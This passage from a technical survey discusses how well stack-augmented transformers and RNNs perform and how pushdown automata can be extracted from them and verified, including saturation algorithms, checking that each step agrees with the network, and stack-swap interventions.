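StackTrans clearly improves on the plain transformer, but the other comparisons are less reliable. Delétang and colleagues' best Stack RNNs did far better on reversal and arithmetic at the same lengths, so the Stack RNNs in this table were probably poorly trained. Li and colleagues tested their stack only on inputs of up to 100 symbols.

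It is also unclear how StackTrans achieves these scores. If the stacks ran over layers here as well, each would make only about five moves per token. Such a stack couldn't store a 500-symbol string to reverse it, and the model would have to use attention for any counting over the whole string.

The main StackTrans model for text has 360 million parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It averaged 44.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for SmolLM2, a transformer of the same size, and 38.7 for OLMo, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Most of the lead over SmolLM2 comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which StackTrans scored 33.6 and SmolLM2 3.2. Without GSM8K, StackTrans averages 45.7 and SmolLM2 45.0. The models were trained on different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the stack.

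In a more controlled comparison using 20 billion training tokens, the validation loss was 3.43 with the stack and 3.52 without it. Forcing the model to push at every step raised the loss to 4.03, worse than having no stack. This suggests that the choice of action matters, but it doesn't show that popping in particular matters, because the change also removed no-operations and all mixtures of actions. The largest StackTrans model, with 7 billion parameters, appears only in short runs that compare training losses across model sizes.

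The researchers also averaged the action weights in each layer while the 360-million-parameter model solved two-digit additions and multiplications. Early layers mostly pushed, and later layers popped more. In multiplication, the middle layers pushed more and the popping came later, which the researchers attribute to the deeper computation. But an average push weight of 0.6 could mean that the model pushes completely in six cases out of ten, or that it always pushes by 0.6. Rounding would be harmless only in the first case. Training penalises evenly spread action weights, which should favour the first case, but the averages don't show whether it does.

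### A test of hierarchical rules

DuSell and Cotterell tested whether a stack makes a network prefer grammatical structure when its training data fit more than one rule. In their main task, a network turns statements into questions, such as "my raven does change" into "does my raven change?" The network could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. In training, both rules always give the same question.

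In "my raven that doesn't sleep does change", the hierarchical rule moves "does" and the linear rule moves "doesn't". A test set of 10,000 such sentences shows which rule a network has learned.

DuSell and Cotterell compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with no stack, a superposition stack or a nondeterministic stack. Some transformers had two stack layers. All the networks were of similar size and were trained on 100,000 examples. None of the simple recurrent networks or LSTMs learned to form questions reliably, even on sentences like those in training. The table gives the transformers' results on the new sentences, averaged over five training runs. The first two columns show the average probability of producing exactly the question that each rule predicts, and the last shows the probability that the first word follows the hierarchical rule.

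| Stack | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.112 | 0.645 |
| One superposition stack | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.325 |
| Two superposition stacks | 0.161 | 0.222 | 0.697 |
| One nondeterministic stack | 0.318 | 0.018 | 0.732 |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 0.191 | 0.067 | 0.862 |

A single nondeterministic stack thus raised the probability of a completely correct question from almost zero to 0.318. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19. On three other tasks the picture was mixed:

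- For German questions, the first word followed the hierarchical rule with probability 1.000 with the nondeterministic stack and 0.868 without a stack. Whole questions were almost never right.
- When changing verbs from past to present tense, the nondeterministic stack raised the hierarchical score from 0.145 to 0.416, but the linear rule still scored higher, at 0.521.
- When turning active sentences into passive ones, no transformer produced whole sentences according to the hierarchical rule. Two superposition stacks were best at moving the right noun, with 0.758 compared with 0.526 for no stack.

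DuSell and Cotterell evaluated the models' outputs but did not trace their stack actions, so it isn't known whether the best transformer used its stack to keep "that doesn't sleep" together. One could check whether the heaviest run on such a sentence pushes at the start of the clause and returns to the same height at the end.

Even then, a PDA could describe only part of the computation. The transformer has to copy most of the input into the output in the original order. DuSell and Cotterell point out that if the sentences could be nested without limit, the language of inputs followed by outputs would not be context-free, so no PDA could recognize it. They therefore tried two stack layers, hoping that the first would parse the input, an attention layer would copy it, and the second stack layer would organize the output.

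### What can be read out

In a transformer that updates its stack at each token, the stack actions are easier to recover than the rest of the automaton. One can plot them token by token and round them to discrete actions, as with a Stack RNN.

A PDA needs a finite stack alphabet, but these transformers push vectors with up to 511 components in DuSell and Chiang's experiments. Clustering these vectors may not give one cluster per letter, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other positions. A vector pushed at the letter a can also encode the letter's position in the string or the letters before it. Popping such a vector could give the network more information than a PDA gets from popping the symbol a.

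Extracting the states is also a problem. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that a recurrent network computes its next state from the current one, whereas a transformer computes each position's vector from the whole string so far. One can still cluster these vectors and treat the clusters as states, but one must then check that the next cluster depends only on the current cluster, the input and the top of the stack, because the architecture does not guarantee it.

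A transformer may bypass its external stack, as Hao and colleagues' LSTMs did, because its other layers can also track nesting. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), transformers with two ordinary layers and no stack learned correctly nested brackets of 20 kinds, up to ten deep. They were right on 98.2 to 100 percent of bracket pairs at least ten positions apart. A finite automaton that stored every possible sequence of open brackets would need more than ten trillion states. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) trains small classifiers to predict stack depth from the hidden vectors of ordinary transformers.

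Nobody appears to have published a complete PDA extracted from a transformer with a learned soft stack. The closest extractions produce finite automata from transformers without stacks. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer by a deterministic automaton with continuous states, then applies L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from queries about its language. A second paper extracts Moore machines, which are finite automata with an output attached to each state.

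Supervision would make the stack easier to interpret. *Pushdown Layers*, by Murty, Sharma and colleagues, gives a transformer a record of how deeply each token is nested in a partial parse, which the model updates as it predicts new tokens. The entries have a known meaning from the start, but the training data include the parses, so the model doesn't have to discover when to push and pop.

The best candidate for a first extraction is probably DuSell and Chiang's transformer with one superposition layer, trained on marked palindromes. Its plotted actions on one string already match those of the two-state machine. To complete the automaton, one would need to find how the first two layers determine each action, which letters the pushed vectors represent, and how the last two layers turn the stack readings into predictions.

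## How to check an extracted automaton against its network

Running an extracted automaton and its network on test strings, or comparing the automaton with a known one, tests only which strings the automaton accepts. Checking whether the network runs that automaton internally requires recording the network's steps and interfering with its stack.

### How deep string tests reach

In its largest test, the rounded palindrome network correctly classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols. The longest legal strings in that test have seven letters on each side of the marker, so the result only shows that the network can store and retrieve seven letters. Sun and colleagues did not treat the perfect score as proof, and they then extracted the automaton and examined its rules.

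Checking every string quickly becomes impractical at greater depths. Ten letters on each side require strings of 21 symbols, and there are about 15.7 billion strings up to that length. With twenty letters on each side, there are about $5.5 \times 10^{19}$, which would take more than 1,700 years to check at a billion strings per second.

It is better to choose the test strings deliberately. There are 1,048,576 legal strings with twenty letters on each side. Adding every string that differs from one of them in a single symbol brings the total to at most 87 million. Among illegal strings, a slightly wrong machine is most likely to fail on these near misses.

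Random sampling comes with a guarantee, but often a weak one. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, compare a network with a series of candidate automata. For the $i$-th candidate they draw

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\Big)$$

random examples. If the network and the candidate agree on all of them, the candidate passes. The probability of ever passing an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples is at most $\delta$. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.005$, the first comparison takes 1,199 examples.

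This fraction depends on how one draws the examples. Marked palindromes are so rare that an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly pass a comparison with a perfect palindrome network on uniformly drawn strings of length 15.

### Comparing two automata

If the target language is known, one can check strings of every length at once by testing whether the extracted automaton is equivalent to a correct one, meaning that they accept the same language. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that an algorithm can decide this for deterministic PDAs, the kind that Sun and colleagues had extracted. In 1993, when that question was still open, Sun and colleagues wrote that no algorithm can tell whether two PDAs are equivalent, which is true of PDAs in general.

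The algorithm may be very slow. Jančar (2018), in *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars*, describes the complexity as "far from clear". The problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. The best upper bound, due to Colin Stirling, is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the size of the machines. Some special cases are much easier:

| Machines | Is equivalence decidable? | Known complexity |
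|---|---|---|
| PDAs in general | no | |
| Deterministic PDAs | yes | between polynomial time and a tower of exponentials |
| Deterministic PDAs with one stack symbol | yes | polynomial time |
| Deterministic PDAs with one state | yes | about $n^6$ steps for a grammar of size $n$ |

The third row comes from a result by Böhm, Göller and Jančar, reported in *Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs* (2014). The fourth comes from *A Note on Limited Pushdown Alphabets in Stateless Deterministic Pushdown Automata* (2012). The one-symbol case covers machines that only count, such as the one Sun and colleagues extracted for parentheses. No algorithm can decide whether one deterministic PDA accepts everything another accepts, even when both have only one state.

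Comparison is also easy if the input symbol alone determines whether the machine pushes, pops or does neither. *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014) calls such machines visibly pushdown automata. For brackets, both machines could push on every opening bracket and pop on every closing one. Their stacks then always have the same height, so a single PDA can simulate both, using pairs of states and pairs of stack symbols. The two languages differ exactly when this combined machine can reach a configuration in which only one of the two accepts.

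The marked palindrome machines are not visibly pushdown automata, because they push an a before the marker and pop on an a after it. But the two-state machine and the extracted seven-state machine still push and pop at the same times until they reach a trap state. After that neither can accept, so the comparison can stop there, and the combined machine works for them too. The combined machine doesn't work for the variant that holds the latest letter in its state, because that variant pushes nothing on the first letter. Checking it requires the general algorithm or a separate proof.

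### Pairs that the tree search can miss

All these comparisons depend on the extracted table of moves being complete. The tree search that produced it treats each pair of a state and a stack reading as a node, and expands each node only once. But when the machine pops, the next reading depends on what is beneath the top symbol, which the node doesn't record, so the search can miss moves.

A made-up machine shows what can go wrong. It starts in state $q$ with an empty stack and follows these rules:

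| Situation | On reading a | On reading b | On reading c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$, empty stack | push a | push b | go to $r$ |
| $q$, a or b on top | push a | no-operation | pop and go to $r$ |
| $r$, any stack | no-operation | no-operation | no-operation |

Sun and colleagues check each new node against the previous levels of the tree, so the search goes level by level:

| Node expanded | Full stack at that point | New nodes |
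|---|---|---|
| $q$, empty | empty | ($q$, a), ($q$, b), ($r$, empty) |
| $q$, a on top | a | none |
| $q$, b on top | b | none |
| $r$, empty | empty | none |

The search stops with four nodes. But on the string bac, the machine pushes b, pushes a on top of it, then pops the a and goes to $r$ with b on top. The search misses ($r$, b) because it expanded ($q$, a) when a was alone on the stack and did not expand it again when it reached ($q$, a) with b underneath. It misses ($r$, a) for the same reason, although aac leads there.

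Nothing interesting happens in $r$ in this machine, but a trained network's controller could do anything at ($r$, b), including accept, and the extracted automaton would have no rule for that case.

The palindrome network should have run into this problem. Just after the marker, the seven-state machine is in state 2 with a on top or in state 3 with b on top. The search first reaches these situations on ac and bc, when the stack holds only one letter. The next match empties the stack, so a search that followed the description literally would probably never reach state 6 with a letter still to match, although every legal string of five or more symbols does. The published diagram nevertheless contains the moves for this situation. In its caption, Sun and colleagues mention feeding in various strings "whenever needed", so they apparently did more than their description of the search requires.

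A safer method computes the controller's move for every combination of rounded state, stack reading and input, including those the search doesn't find. This makes the table complete, but some of its rows may describe situations that never occur. Finding out which situations can occur requires considering the symbols buried in the stack.

### Saturation

Saturation algorithms compute reachability for a PDA. A PDA can reach infinitely many stacks, but a finite automaton can recognize exactly those it can reach, a result that Carayol and Hague (2014), in *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems*, trace back to Büchi. Büchi's procedure took exponential time, and Didier Caucal found the first polynomial one. The usual version comes from Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler (1997), in *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*. It works backwards from a set of target situations to find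 every situation from which the PDA can reach one of them.

The algorithm builds a finite automaton that reads a stack from top to bottom, starting in the PDA's current state. An arrow $q \xrightarrow{a} r$ between two PDA states means that from $q$ with a on top, the PDA can reach $r$ with that a removed, whatever lies beneath it. There is only one rule for adding arrows:

> If the PDA can move from state $p$ to state $q$ by replacing $A$ on top of the stack with $w$, and the finite automaton can already read $w$ from $q$ to $s$, we add the arrow $p \xrightarrow{A} s$.

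For the made-up machine, suppose we want to know whether it can ever be in state $r$ with b on top. We start with an arrow $r \xrightarrow{b} f$, where $f$ is an accepting state that reads any remaining symbols and stays in $f$. The symbol ⊥ marks the bottom of the stack. Three additions are enough:

| Move of the PDA | What the finite automaton can already read | Arrow added |
|---|---|---|
| on c, pop a and go to $r$ | nothing needs reading | $q \xrightarrow{a} r$ |
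| on a, push a on top of b | $q \xrightarrow{a} r \xrightarrow{b} f$ | $q \xrightarrow{b} f$ |
| on b, push b onto the empty stack | $q \xrightarrow{b} f \xrightarrow{⊥} f$ | $q \xrightarrow{⊥} f$ |

The finite automaton now accepts the starting situation, state $q$ with only ⊥ on the stack. The PDA can therefore reach ($r$, b), and reading the three moves in reverse order gives the string bac.

The algorithm misses nothing, because once the rule has no more arrows to add, every situation that leads in one move to an accepted situation is itself accepted. It also reports no false paths, because each arrow stands for moves that the PDA can make. It stops after at most about $|Q|^2|\Gamma|$ additions, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $|\Gamma|$ the number of stack symbols. For the palindrome network, with its sixteen binary states, this is roughly a thousand. One can repeat the calculation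 for each pair of state and top symbol, or use a forward version that finds all reachable situations at once.

Saturation could settle two questions about the networks of Sun and colleagues. The first is whether their puzzling merger of two states for $1^n0^n$ was safe, which depends on whether the network can end a string in state (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) with an empty stack. The second is whether the rounded palindrome network accepts any illegal string after leaving its trap state. To answer this, one would extend the state with a flag that turns on when the network enters the trap, then check whether the network can reach a non-trap state with the flag on and the stack empty.

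Both answers would apply only to the rounded network, because saturation works on a finite table of moves with whole symbols on the stack.

### Comparing every step

To test the original network, one runs it without rounding anything, records its values, and rounds only the record. At every step, the rounded state, action and stack should match the automaton's. Sun and colleagues published enough numbers to do this by hand for the legal string bacab:

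| Symbol read | Rounded state | Action | Automaton | Excess stack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1011 | 1.0000 | state 2, push | 0 |
| a | 1101 | 0.9540 | state 4, push | −0.0460 |
| c | 0011 | 0.0625 | state 2, no-operation | 0.0165 |
| a | 0111 | −0.9989 | state 6, pop | 0.0176 |
| b | 0111 | −0.9858 | state 6, pop | 0.0318 |

All five steps match, and no state neuron comes closer to the threshold of 0.5 than 0.1921. These margins are worth reporting because a network that matches with values like 0.51 may fail on the next string.

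The check should compare all three parts. A test of the states alone would have missed the error at the last step of ababcbaba, where the network's action rounds wrongly but its state rounds correctly to state 6.

The test strings should be much longer than those in training, and mostly legal or nearly legal, because random strings would soon lead a palindrome network into its trap state. A useful set would contain words of 10, 100 and 1,000 letters, each followed by the marker and its reversal. It would include words with long runs of one letter, and copies of the strings with a mismatch at different depths. The experimenters should not have used any of these strings to choose the clusters or thresholds.

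The step where the automaton and the network first differ is more informative than the percentage of matching steps, which stays high if the network goes wrong only at the end of a long string. An excess length that stays flat as strings get longer suggests that the network corrects its errors. If the excess rises steadily, one can estimate where the network will fail.

When the automaton and the network disagree, a second comparison helps to find the cause. At each step, one rounds the network's state and reading, looks up the corresponding move in the table, and checks whether the network makes it, rather than letting the automaton run by itself. If the network fails this check while its state and reading are close to their ideal values, the table probably contains a wrong rule. If it fails only when the reading is a mixture, as at the end of ababcbaba, the table may be right and accumulated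 error is the more likely cause.

If the automaton's output matches the network's on all of 10,000 random strings, one can be 95 percent confident that the two differ on fewer than about 0.03 percent of strings drawn the same way. This bound doesn't cover strings longer than those tested. Covering them requires a proof, such as the stability theorem for sharpened stacks.

### Changing the stack during a run

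Perfect step agreement doesn't show that the network uses its stack to decide. For a palindrome network, a good first test is to change the letter at the bottom of the stack. Suppose the network has read abc, so its stack holds a with b on top. If we replace the a with b, a network that uses its stack correctly should accept the continuation bb and reject ba. A network that decides from a copy of the word in its hidden state would still accept ba.

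Changing a buried letter has the advantage of preserving the current reading. Overwriting the top letter can create a combination of state and reading that never occurs in normal runs. As the seven-state machine showed, an automaton with the right language may then respond quite differently from the two-state machine.

We can use this sensitivity to tell automata apart. In the next test, we stop two runs just after the marker and swap their stacks, leaving the controller's state unchanged. For each of three machines that recognize the marked palindromes, the table gives the shortest continuation that the first run should accept after the swap.

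| Runs whose stacks we swap | Two-state machine | Seven-state machine | Variant that holds a letter in its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| abbc and bac | ab | cab | bb |
| bbc and aabc | baa | baa | baa |

Without the swap, the first run in the top row would accept bba on every machine. After the swap, the two-state machine has b and a on its stack and accepts them in reverse order. The seven-state machine is in state 3 with a on top, so it behaves as if the marker had not come yet. The variant still holds the b from abb and has only the other run's b on its stack. In the bottom row, both words end in b, so the controllers' states fit the new stacks and the machines make the same predictions. Both swaps test whether the network uses its stack, and the top-row swap also tests which of the three machines the network runs.

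A Dyck-2 machine has the same stack after "()[" as after "[", so swapping the network's stacks between these two prefixes should not change its behaviour. If the behaviour does change, the network's stack probably contains information that the automaton leaves out, such as the position in the string.

How one changes the stack's contents depends on the type of stack. In the NNPDA, relabeling a segment is enough. In a network that pushes vectors, one should copy a vector from another run. If the controller receives a reading computed before the change, one also has to update that reading.

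The choice of continuations affects the score because most are illegal both before and after a swap. A network that ignored its stack would therefore agree with the automaton on most random continuations. The informative ones are those for which the automaton predicts a different verdict after the swap. The tests for each swap should include at least one continuation that should become legal and one that should become illegal.

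### Methods that ignore the stack

Some extraction methods don't need an external stack. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract grammars from ordinary LSTMs. They use L*, which builds a series of increasingly large finite automata from the network's outputs. Comparing each automaton with groups of the network's hidden states helps find strings that the automaton still misclassifies.

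No finite automaton can recognize $a^nb^n$, but the series can show a pattern. Ideally, the first automaton accepts only ab, the second also accepts aabb, and the third also accepts aaabbb. Yellin and Weiss identify the piece each automaton adds to the previous one and where it attaches. Here, the piece is always another ab, inserted between an a and a b. They turn this into a rule and then into a grammar, in which S can become ab or aSb. To filter out noise, they ignore any piece that appears only once in the series.

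The method was tested on 15 languages, with a small LSTM trained on samples of each. The extracted grammar was correct for ten, partly correct for one and incorrect for four. Three of the failures involved brackets with alternative forms, such as "ab or cd". L* added the alternatives in different rounds, and the method couldn't combine them into one rule. In the fourth, the finite automata required an extra symbol between every pair of brackets, and the grammar reproduced this error. The method also can't express marked palindromes.

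Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to generalize to depths where the LSTM fails, so the two are not supposed to agree on every string.

*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig, Finkel and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns grammars for visibly pushdown languages, for which the experimenter specifies in advance which symbols open and close a level of nesting. The method represents each correctly nested string as a tree and learns an automaton that reads these trees. To find errors in the automaton, it samples random strings and searches through the network's hidden states. The method can't learn palindromes, which are not a visibly pushdown language, as Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) confirm in online comments on the paper.

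The method never runs the network on badly nested strings and assumes that the network rejects them. Da Silva and Yovine tested this assumption on a transformer trained on Dyck-1. The extracted grammar was exactly the two-rule Dyck-1 grammar. But when they ran the transformer on 12,001 badly nested strings, it accepted 9,535, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. The grammar therefore did not have even language agreement with the network.

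A method that uses only the network's answers can't establish step agreement either, however many strings it tries. Suppose one network runs the two-state palindrome machine and another runs the variant with a letter in its state. The two networks always give the same answers, so the method must extract the same automaton from both. But their stacks differ after the first letter, so the extracted automaton can match the steps of at most one network.

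Looking at hidden states to find errors doesn't solve this problem, because the final grammar still defines only which strings are legal. An ordinary LSTM may have nothing that corresponds to the grammar's stack. *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Computation* finds that recurrent networks with finite precision behave more like finite-state machines than like machines with stacks, even on Dyck languages.

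These methods can still help check an automaton extracted from a network with a stack. They provide a second description of the network's language that doesn't depend on how anyone rounded its states and actions. If the two descriptions disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong.
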